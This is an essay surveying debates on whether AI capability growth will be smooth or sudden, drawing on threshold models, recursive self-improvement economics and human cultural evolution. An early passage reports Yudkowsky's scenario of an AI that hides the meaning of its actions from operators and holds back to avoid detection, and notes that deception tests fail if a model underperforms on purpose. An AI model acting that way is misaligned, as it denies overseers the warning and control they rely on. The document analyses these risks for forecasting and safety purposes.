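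Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a model for deception while they train it. If its abilities grow continuously, it can't go from deceiving badly to deceiving dangerously well in one training step. The developers can see the scores rise and slow down or stop. They can also try safety methods while the model is still a mediocre deceiver, when they can survive mistakes. With a true discontinuity, the developers get no warning from the tests until it is too late. Kulveit thinks many disagreements about AI safety come from people's intuitions about whether progress will be continuous, and that single pieces of evidence rarely change those intuitions.

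One reader objected that released models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, always come in separate steps. But a model passes through intermediate stages during training, and some jumps look smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of the date. Kulveit gives AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero as an example.

Yudkowsky agrees that there will be intermediate systems. He expects an AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators to come before one that can hide all of it, though perhaps only two hours before. He thinks the earlier AI will hold back to avoid getting caught. AI behaviour can therefore change suddenly even if ability grows smoothly.

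This is a good reason not to wait for small disasters as a warning. It is a weaker objection to Kulveit's tests, which measure the ability to deceive and can work even if the AI never seriously attempts anything. But they work only if the AI doesn't fail them on purpose and the steep stretch lasts long enough for somebody to read the results.

### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that progress in AI will be smooth because most innovation is. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), he calls progress "lumpy" if it comes in a few large advances, and says research has found that most of the value of innovation comes from many small ones. Hanson does expect rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world because he thinks no team will find an advance big enough to leave all the others behind.

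Hanson's proposed test uses citations. Some papers get far more citations than others, but when each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year, the distributions look nearly the same in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually uneven, and he expected that they weren't.

A few days later he noted that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on how big it is. The best paper in a field of tiny advances would then get as many citations as the best paper in a field of huge ones, and citations wouldn't measure lumpiness at all. He considered this unlikely, but without evidence against it, the test is weak. A commenter raised a different problem, that many small improvements each left the power of the atomic bomb at zero until together they took it to 22 kilotons.

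Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence for lumpiness, because it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better than earlier programs. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how large earthquakes usually are, though two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. That is fair, but earthquakes are an awkward comparison for the smooth view, because nearly all of them are small and a few of the largest release most of the energy.

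AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) reports that Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away and unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning. Progress since then makes a century look far too long, but progress can be fast without coming in large jumps.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect its effects to be gradual even if its capabilities improve suddenly. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025), they argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the economy. Companies first have to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise, and societies have to settle on laws and norms. This took decades with electricity, computing and the internet.

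*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of the same ideas, divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters make simple apps with these products, and later everyone else adapts. A jump at the first stage has to pass through the other three.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with the atomic bomb. An explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its effects were immediate. They think neither will be true of general AI, partly because AI will become good enough to automate most tasks in some industries much earlier than in others. They also expect workers to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, much as in Ngo's argument.

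AI as Normal Technology distinguishes capability, which belongs to the AI system, from power, which people give it by letting it act. A medical AI might be able to run large experiments on patients, but it won't unless we allow it. A later guide applies this reasoning even to AI that improves itself. The earlier essay was more cautious, conceding that self-improvement might speed up AI research without limit and bring some discontinuities in impact, and it called for early-warning systems.

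*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes both that AI will be adopted slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. The history of electricity is an imperfect guide because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. An AI that can do skilled work could do part of the adapting itself, by writing the new software and training the staff. The remaining limits are those people choose to impose, which will slow AI down only if nearly all companies and governments keep to them.

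Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much of this. He told Christiano that flawless AI translation might come years before general AI without bringing down the barriers to trade and migration, because most of those barriers have nothing to do with language. But he expects the discontinuity to come from an AI that acts without permission.

Christiano expects faster economic growth than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thought it very likely that the world would have a year of 10 percent growth before AI could cause a catastrophe, and his test requires about 19 percent a year for four years. Narayanan and Kapoor say "maybe" to 10 percent growth, but find it far from clear how it would happen. Decades of ordinary growth would therefore support them and count against Christiano, even though both sides expect smooth progress. Yudkowsky also expects ordinary growth until AI progress jumps,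 so GDP figures can't distinguish his view from Narayanan and Kapoor's before then.

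## How thresholds arise in complex systems and what smooths them out

Yudkowsky's argument requires thresholds to be common in complex systems. Many well-understood systems do contain them, but the thresholds have different causes and look different on a graph. Some produce a real jump, some only bend the curve, and some look like a jump to people who take large steps but a slope to those who take small ones.

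### Chain reactions

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below 1, the average chain therefore contains

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

splits before it dies out. That is 2 at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and the chain can grow until it runs out of fuel or blows the material apart.

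The individual neutrons don't behave differently at the critical point. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* points out that they don't start hitting the atoms harder.

People can predict this kind of threshold if they measure the right quantity. As k approaches 1, the chains get longer, so the reading on a neutron counter beside the pile rises. The reciprocal of the reading is roughly proportional to 1 − k, so a graph of it falls towards zero. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago used a graph of this kind to predict which layer of graphite and uranium would make the first reactor critical.

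How fast the reaction grows above the critical point depends on how long each round takes. On the Chicago reactor's first day, k was about 1.0006, which doubles the number of neutrons in about 1,155 rounds. Most neutrons come out at once and finish a round in about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons did this, the output would have doubled roughly every second. But about 0.65 percent of neutrons come out late, by 13 seconds on average. They stretch the average round to about a twelfth of a second and the doubling time to about a minute and a half, which leaves enough time to push in a control rod. When k is above about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, too fast for anyone to react.

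### Networks

Suppose somebody builds roads between randomly chosen pairs of towns until each town has c roads on average. When there are few roads, the towns form small, separate clusters. Let S be the share of all towns that belong to the largest cluster. A town is outside it only if none of its roads leads to a town inside, and the chance of that is exp(−cS). For a very large number of towns, this gives

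S = 1 − exp(−cS)

At c = 0.9 the only solution is zero, meaning that even the largest cluster is a negligible share of the whole. The share is 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at 1.5 and 0.80 at 2. The graph is flat up to c = 1 and then climbs, at first by about two percentage points for every extra hundredth of a road per town. This is a kink and not a jump. (The same equation applies to chain reactions in which the number of further events varies in the simplest random way. At k = 1.1, a chain started by one event has only an 18 percent chance of running away.)

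With a different metric or larger steps, the kink can look like a jump. Among a million towns, the largest cluster contains very roughly a thousand at c = 0.9 and about 176,000 at c = 1.1, so the number of towns a merchant in it can reach grows more than a hundredfold. If the number of roads triples between surveys, taking c from 0.3 to 0.9 to 2.7, the largest cluster contains almost none of the towns in the first two surveys and 92 percent in the third. If an AI's abilities link up in a similar way, the early part of the climb could fall between two released models.

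### Long projects

A third kind of threshold arises when every step of a project has to succeed, as in Yudkowsky's picture of science. If an AI's reliability per step rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the share of 100-step projects it completes rises from 0.003 to 37 to 90 percent.

The same improvement looks like a threshold when testers measure the success rate on projects of a fixed length, but it looks gradual when they measure how long a project the AI can complete half the time. That length is about 7, 69 and 693 steps for the three error rates, so it grows tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold.

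The choice of measure can also make progress look explosive. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a system that makes fewer and fewer mistakes until, on some date, it makes none. Its average time between failures goes to infinity on that date, but its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100.

An AI that can tell when a step has failed can try again. If each try succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, two tries bring the step to 99 percent and three bring it to 99.9. Since most steps succeed on the first try, allowing up to three adds only 11 percent to the work, yet it raises the share of 100-step projects completed from 0.003 percent to 90 percent. Learning to recognise its own mistakes could therefore greatly increase what an AI can finish, even if it became no better at any single try. That seems a more plausible source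 of a large jump than a gradual rise in reliability.

### Crowds and switches

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs two others replaces the person who needed one, the first person still starts, but nobody follows.

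The riot in this example depends on an exact sequence of people, but Granovetter found something similar in crowds where people's requirements followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12.2, the riot stops at about six people, but at 12.3 nearly everybody joins. Even an observer who understood the mechanism perfectly could not measure people's willingness to riot well enough to tell these crowds apart beforehand.

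Feedback of this kind can also make a change hard to undo. Suppose 100 shops are deciding whether to accept a new payment card. Each shop accepts it once the number of shops that already do, plus a subsidy measured in the same units, exceeds that shop's requirement. The requirements average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. As the subsidy rises from 0 to 28, the number of shops accepting the card rises only to three. At 29, nearly all of them accept it. If the subsidy then ends, they keep accepting the card because so many others do, and it would take a penalty of 29 to make them stop.

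The shops have two stable states over a wide range of subsidies, and their history determines which one they are in. However slowly the subsidy rises, they can't settle anywhere between three and nearly 100. This is a true jump, although a graph against time could still show a steep slope, because the shops may take months to follow one another. Shallow lakes can behave similarly. Fertiliser feeds algae, which cloud the water and kill the plants on the bottom. Without those plants to hold it down, mud clouds the water further, so cutting the fertiliser back to its old level doesn't clear the lake.

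AI adoption across an economy could jump without any jump in what AI can do, for example if companies let AI agents negotiate for them only once enough of their suppliers do the same.

### Adding thresholds together

A system with thousands of thresholds can be smoother than a system with one. Suppose AI goes from useless to perfect at each of 10,000 tasks when some input passes that task's critical point. If the critical points lie at random between 0 and 100, each unit of input adds about 100 tasks, give or take ten, and the total number of tasks AI can do usually stays within about one percent of a straight line.

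This smoothing works only if the thresholds are small and independent. Suppose a tenth of the tasks require the same missing ability, which AI acquires when the input reaches 60. The other tasks add 0.9 percentage points per unit of input, and at 60 the total jumps by ten points. If the input grows by one unit a year, about 11 years of progress arrive at once, enough for a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. If only 2 percent of the tasks require that ability, the jump equals about two years of progress, and few people would notice it.

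The threshold view would hold even if only a tenth of the tasks AI might do depended on one missing ability, provided those tasks needed nothing else that arrives later. If each task also needs its own data, tools or permission, AI will start doing them one at a time and there will be no jump.

One possible shared cause is the general ability that, according to the argument in the second section, lets humans do every science. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), suggests another. He says that wherever people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He expects the same in AI research because its results are also easy to check. Checkable answers may well be a shared cause, but a few years is long enough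 for several generations of models, and different fields have gone through the change at different times, so the result so far has more often been steep slopes than a single jump.

Some systems also counteract runaway growth. In most power reactors, hotter fuel captures more neutrons without splitting, which brings k back down to 1. A small excess above 1 therefore raises the power to a new steady level instead of destroying the reactor. Research may also slow itself if each discovery makes the next one harder, though this effect might be too weak to stop the growth.

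### Looking for thresholds in nature

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) looked for thresholds in 36 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many earlier ones. Together they covered more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental pressures on natural communities. If ecosystems collapse once the pressure passes a critical value, the effects should fall into separate clumps of small and large ones, or their spread should change abruptly. The team rarely detected either pattern. In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the size of the effects changed with the pressure, and stronger pressure generally brought progressively larger and more varied effects.

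Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that ecologists should stop expecting thresholds they can use to manage nature. They also doubted that anyone could calculate a "safe" amount of pressure, because even weak pressures had highly variable effects. A pressure could therefore be unsafe even if no threshold was visible.

Other ecologists objected that experiments and observations had already established thresholds in many individual ecosystems. They argued that if each lake turns cloudy at its own level of fertiliser, a study that pools the lakes will find a smooth response. The 10,000 tasks above add up to a nearly straight line for the same reason. Measurement noise also hides thresholds, and a threshold can move over time. Hillebrand and colleagues' own simulations support this objection, because small variations were enough to hide thresholds that the simulated ecosystems had.

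The objection seems right, but it makes the premise about complex systems less useful for forecasting. Ecosystems may often contain thresholds, but people who looked at thousands of measurements without knowing the mechanism in each case mostly couldn't find them. The same could be true of AI. A capability index averages over many tests, so it could rise smoothly even if individual abilities appear suddenly. It would jump only if many abilities appeared together or one had a very large weight.

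### AI that improves AI

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* calls feedback loops a common cause of thresholds. In one such loop, AI improves AI. Economists and AI researchers have modeled a simple version in which AI does all the research and computing power is fixed. In this model, "software quality" means how much research the AI can do with that computing power.

Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double the quality once, the total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 0.7 that is 2.7 times as much research for each doubling, but the improved AI works only twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 2.7/2, or 1.35, times as long as the last. In general, each doubling takes

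2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | 2nd doubling (months) | 5th doubling (months) | 10th doubling (months) | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16.2 | 39 | 174 | keeps slowing |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 16.7 | keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | steady doubling |
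| 1.05 | 0.97 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 8.9 | infinite after 31 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 4.2 | infinite after 9 years |

The critical point is r = 1. Below it, the doublings get further apart, and above it, they get so close together that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Nobody expects software to become infinitely good, but growth could follow the formula through many doublings before reaching a limit.

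Crossing r = 1 wouldn't cause an immediate, visible jump. If r is 0.95, the second doubling takes 12.4 months, and if r is 1.05, it takes 11.6. That difference is much too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in research. The paths separate slowly, and ten doublings take about 12 years at r = 0.95 and just under nine at r = 1.05. In this respect r resembles k in a reactor with very slow neutrons.

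Progress could still jump when AI takes over the research. If automation suddenly made the work ten times as fast, a year would bring ten years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a discontinuity of nine years, just short of AI Impacts' cut-off. But this would be a change of slope, and it would be sudden only if AI took over the last tasks suddenly. Ord adds that self-improvement could make the jumps between released models larger. If a company releases a model every six months and its internal progress rises from one doubling in that time to five, the public will see a 32-fold step between releases, even though the company's researchers saw every stage.

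### Delays and crowded laboratories

The formula treats improvement as continuous, but an AI can't use its successor's abilities until somebody has designed and trained the successor. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time". However much each round improves the AI, only a finite number of rounds fit into a finite period unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

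For example, Ord describes an old model in which AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, the faster AI does it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. If no round can take less than a month, the first five doublings take just under four years, and from then on the speed doubles every month. This is ordinary exponential growth, though it still multiplies the speed about 4,000 times a year.

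Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, and expects an explosion to go through several stages. Progress would first grow exponentially at human speed. As AI took over and the rounds got shorter, growth would accelerate until it became exponential again at machine speed, and it would finally level off.

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the number of researchers doesn't help if they all do the same work. One example is a robot factory whose productivity couldn't double in ten minutes however many engineers joined the team, because they would have to test one change before they could design the next. A laboratory can use only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and raising that limit also takes research.

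If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual model still holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up growth but doesn't make it accelerate forever. Trammell also thinks the limit might make a large one-time jump when AI replaces human researchers, because copies of an AI can share code, notes and results without years of training. But copies also tend to share the same biases, which limits how useful a million of them would be.

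### How strong the loop is

Nobody has measured r directly for AI that does its own research. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the human research effort grew. Economists usually break r into two parts. One, λ, measures how well extra researchers work side by side, and the other, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then r = λ/β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2. (The doubling times in the table assume that λ is 1. A lower λ brings them closer to 12 months without moving the critical point.)

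Ideas can therefore get harder to find while r stays above 1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that this makes an explosion less likely. They are right, but an explosion still depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the extra research can make up for.

In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that r might well be above 1, so that automating AI research could set off an explosion in software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended this work by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a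 20 percent chance that at least ten would.

On these estimates, even the most dramatic year of an intelligence explosion would probably fall below AI Impacts' cut-off for a moderate discontinuity. Several such years in a row could add up to a far larger discontinuity, but only if developers released nothing in between.

Past estimates of r for computer vision, language models and programs that learn by trial and error all leave a substantial chance that r is above 1, according to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The post argues that these estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and it recommends experiments. Trammell proposes one in which larger and larger groups of AI agents try to make the training of a small language model more efficient within a fixed time. This would show how large a group can get before extra agents mostly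 repeat one another's work.

There are also feedback loops outside software. Better AI can help design chips, and the money it earns can pay for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth explodes if all the loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

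*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. For example, if making AI 1 percent better speeds up research by 0.5 percent, and speeding up research by 1 percent makes AI 0.4 percent better, then a 1 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.2 percent improvement. A rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on their own, though they seem to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get better at the tests used in AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

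Two of the people who wrote the paper work at METR, which tests AI models. In a METR note (2026), they call the calculation very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as models become more capable, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Smith, Naam's main reasons are that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in ability brings a smaller gain in speed, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, and progress shows no sign of accelerating. The last reason has weakened, since METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had accelerated and guessed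 that AI was responsible for most of it. Naam admits he may be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

On a scale where a loop can sustain itself at a strength of 1, Naam's estimate puts the present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. According to the formula for chain reactions, each improvement made without AI's help then leads to further improvements that bring the total to roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times the original. The total would be twice the original at a strength of 0.5 and ten times at 0.9. If the loop strengthens gradually, people should therefore see research speed up a great deal before the loop can sustain itself, much as Fermi's team saw the neutron count rise. They would get no such warning if a single new model took the strength from 0.2 to above 1.

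Measurements near the critical point may also fail to reveal whether growth will explode. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can't prove it either way, because weak returns at one stage can be followed by strong ones later. Even monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30, could continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. Near the critical point, tiny differences in the strength of the loop or in the generation time lead to completely different futures, and the available measures of AI's ability are rough and noisy.

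## Whether communication and culture were a threshold for humans, and whether that carries over to AI

Yudkowsky's main example of a threshold is human communication or culture, which may have set people apart from other animals. The example supports his argument only if culture had a critical point and AI has a similar one ahead of it.

### How knowledge builds up

Suppose the people in each generation pass on a share f of what they know. They also discover eight new things for every hundred they already know, by improving or combining them, and think of one more from nothing. If K is the number of things the group knows, then

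next K = (f + 0.08) × K + 1

If people pass on 80 percent of their knowledge, the total settles at about eight things, and at 90 percent it settles at 50. Above 92 percent it never stops growing. At 93 percent it grows by about 1 percent a generation, or more than fiftyfold in 10,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

This critical point is like the one in a chain reaction. Slightly better copying could be the difference between a species that never gets beyond simple tools and one that eventually builds computers, yet the generation that crossed this point would notice nothing unusual.

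Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a richer version. A group starts with two of the ten simple skills it could invent. In each of 5,000 steps, it invents another of the ten, combines two skills, modifies one or loses one. When more than half of the steps were losses, culture didn't build up, and some groups at times had none. At exactly half, it built up a little. At 40 percent, groups had many more skills, and those skills were much more complex and useful. At still lower rates, culture almost always built up. The loss rate alone explained 75 percent of the variation between groups, while inventing skills from scratch made no significant difference.

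A critical point at one half isn't surprising, because that is where losses begin to outnumber gains. Lewis and Laland also changed the loss rate ten percentage points at a time, so a gradual change could have looked like a jump. They did find that losses mattered most in other simulations where the rates varied independently. But they point out that nobody has measured how accurately animals of each species copy one another. The simulation therefore shows that a small improvement in copying could have been enough, but not that our ancestors made one at the right moment.

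In a model of how brains and learning evolve together, *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* finds a critical accuracy of about 85 percent if most animals already learn from one another. If most of them learn alone, a more plausible starting point, the figure rises to nearly 100 percent, because learning from others brings little benefit when the others know little that is useful. This might explain why so few species have crossed the threshold, though the model's assumptions were chosen to favour learning alone and may exaggerate the effect.

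Laboratory experiments also support the general idea. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes chains of participants who pass on designs for paper aeroplanes, hand-axes or baskets. The designs are more likely to keep improving when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partly connected.

Language may also have had a critical point. In 2000 the mathematician Martin Nowak and two colleagues modelled when natural selection would favour combining words into messages over using a separate signal for each event. A speaker with ten nouns and ten verbs can describe 100 events with only 20 words, but one with two of each needs four words for four events, no fewer than with separate signals. Nowak's team found that selection favours combining words only if the number of events worth describing exceeds a threshold.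 Even after that number passed the threshold, language could still have taken a very long time to develop.

### How many people it takes

Population size could also have a critical point. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) argues that Tasmania had too few people to maintain its more difficult skills.

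In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, and a few lucky ones surpass the person they copied. If β measures how much the results vary, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

A skill improves if the number of learners, N, is greater than exp(α/β − 0.577). Keeping the skill from declining takes about 620 learners if α/β is 7, about 1,670 if it is 8, and about 4,550 if it is 9. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800 learners, enough to maintain the easiest of these three skills but not the other two.

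Because each skill has its own critical population, an isolated group can lose its hardest skills while the easier ones improve. The losses are also slow. The Rocky Cape site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago and one for every 15 about 3,000 years later. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools.

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, extended the model to many groups that exchange members, and found that more migration has the same effect as a larger population. They use this to explain why shell ornaments and abstract art appeared in southern Africa 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared, and became common again from about 40,000 years ago. The ornaments and art could have disappeared and returned without any change in people's brains if contact between groups fell below the critical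 level and later recovered.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the models linking population size to cultural complexity and the historical evidence for them. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if children learn only from a parent or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. They say that the only artefact we know the Tasmanians stopped making is the bone point, which takes little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing it on something rough. Later Tasmanians still made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, only two found that population size mattered.

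Later that year Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that children learn from their parents first but later copy people who do better. In the original model, even a little copying of this kind only slows the change and does not alter the critical population size. They added that a census gives the wrong population size if neighbouring peoples share ideas. They left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper.

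Henrich and colleagues' model supports the claim that culture can have a critical population, but the evidence that prehistoric peoples rose above or fell below one is much weaker. Their answer about the census is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can attribute a failed comparison to unrecorded contacts.

### What the tools show

Stone tools provide a much longer record. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps that went into making them. To estimate what toolmakers could do without building on earlier generations' work, they looked at chimpanzees and other primates, at inexperienced people chipping stone, and at random chipping. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives these ranges:

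| Period | Steps to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on accumulated culture by about 600,000 years ago. The most complex tools gained one step in the 1.2 million years before that date and 11 in the 600,000 years after it, about 22 times the earlier rate. This looks like a threshold, but the later period spans some 24,000 generations, and it is too broad to show whether complexity jumped at the beginning or climbed throughout. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives only a wide range for the first signs of accumulated culture, from about 750,000 to 125,000 years ago.

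People may have passed on toolmaking long before they improved it much. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dates of early African sites long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge. If each generation learned from the last, this resembles the simple model below 92 percent, where a group keeps some knowledge but never accumulates much. But beginners can make the simplest tools without a teacher, so people may instead have reinvented them many times.

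Many archaeologists have seen a later jump about 45,000 years ago, when art, ornaments, musical instruments and better hunting equipment appeared in Europe and western Asia within a fairly short time. In 2000 Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that this "revolution" looked sudden because researchers had concentrated on Europe. They found that the same kinds of behaviour had appeared in Africa at different places and times over a far longer period, and that people had later carried them to other continents.

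### A threshold in a laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) observed a social threshold directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, which studied how a committed minority can overturn an established convention. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. Once a group had agreed, participants working with the researchers began pushing for a different norm. Minorities below 25 percent failed, but at 25 percent the group changed abruptly, so adding a fifth activist in a group of 20 could change the convention.

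The researchers expect the critical share to vary with the setting. In 2025 Andrea Baronchelli, one of Centola's co-authors, and two other researchers reported similar tipping points in groups of language models. But as with Granovetter's rioters, such thresholds concern what a group does, so they are better evidence for jumps in how people or AI agents behave together than for jumps in AI's abilities.

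### From chimpanzees to AI

The argument from human evolution is that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still have similar brains, but only humans developed science and spread across the planet. Since evolution works in small steps, some fairly small change must have made an enormous difference. A small change by AI developers might do the same.

Christiano replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. A chimpanzee slightly better at inventing or teaching may have had hardly any more offspring than its neighbours, so these abilities could remain poor for a very long time and then improve rapidly once they began to increase the number of offspring. Developers who reward each small gain shouldn't leave such a large improvement unmade for long.

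Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended this reply with the example of a physicist who suddenly needs abstract algebra. After years of physics, the physicist learns it much faster than most beginners would. A graph of the physicist's skill at algebra would show a jump even if their skill at physics rose steadily.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* objects that if evolution takes only small steps and ability still rose sharply, there must be cliffs, places where a small change has a huge effect. A method that always follows the steepest way up should meet more cliffs than one that moves less directly, so aiming directly at intelligence could make jumps more likely. The post also questions whether developers can aim at intelligence directly, because they have only substitutes such as performance on narrow tasks. A commenter replied that, on Christiano's account, evolution began selecting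 for intelligence very late and then made fast but possibly continuous progress, which tells us little about AI either way.

The commenter's answer is persuasive. A few million years contain more than 100,000 human generations, enough for a great many small improvements.

### Ngo's doubts about the reply

In 2020 Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along. The second is that people will continually find and use whatever simple changes make AI much more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a 50 percent chance of being true and the second 30 percent.

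Ngo considered three possible reasons why other animals lack advanced culture:

- Culture may not be worth much until a species can already copy well or lives in large groups (40 percent). Ngo's example is that raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90 to 95 percent doubles the average length of a chain of learners.
- Evolution may have missed an easy improvement because it acts mainly on individuals (45 percent). The first animal able to speak gains nothing if no other animal can understand it, and listeners also need some reason to trust what they hear.
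- The necessary skills may be too complicated to evolve without many others (15 percent).

Only the explanation that evolution missed something easy clearly supports Christiano. The other two suggest that a mind can gain a lot quickly once it has the right foundations. In response to the copying example, a reader argued that some skills are much easier to pass on than others. Catching a fish and building a house might each have a sharp threshold, but if the thresholds are far apart, the number of skills a species can pass on still grows gradually. Ngo thought this was a good point. Henrich's model also supports it, since each skill in the model has its own critical population.

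Ngo was even less confident that AI developers would avoid evolution's mistakes. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in a 1969 book. He also doubted that anyone who watched chimpanzees and knew of no species with culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that more general abilities follow, rather than selecting directly for what they want.

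If the two claims are independent, Ngo's figures give only a 15 percent chance that both are true. Another reader asked why he had then moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. Ngo answered that after several layers of argument and counterargument, he was no longer sure they were discussing the considerations that mattered. His caution seems justified, because even if Christiano's reply fails and the comparison with chimpanzees regains its original force, it is still a single case.

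### Starting with human knowledge

By the 2021 chat, Ngo had another reason to think that AI wouldn't repeat the human jump. Early humans had no species more advanced than themselves to learn from, so the change was sharp when they began to accumulate culture. AI learns from humans from the start, so in the simple model it begins with an enormous K instead of building it up from nothing.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a related argument in 2023. An animal may learn a great deal, but most of that knowledge dies with it because its offspring inherit only its genes. Humans progressed vastly faster once they could pass on what they had learned instead of losing nearly all of it. Pope argued that AI developers have no comparable loss to eliminate, because training improves the AI directly and they can keep the results. He still thought progress could become very fast once AI contributed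 to AI research.

Byrnes, who expects a new kind of algorithm to replace language models, replied in early 2025 that people created all of the culture they inherit, without a more advanced teacher. They thought of ideas, kept the ones that made sense and built on them. An AI that learned in this open-ended way could go far beyond the human knowledge it started with. On this view, AI starts with the culture humans have already built, but the ability that produced that culture might still arrive suddenly.

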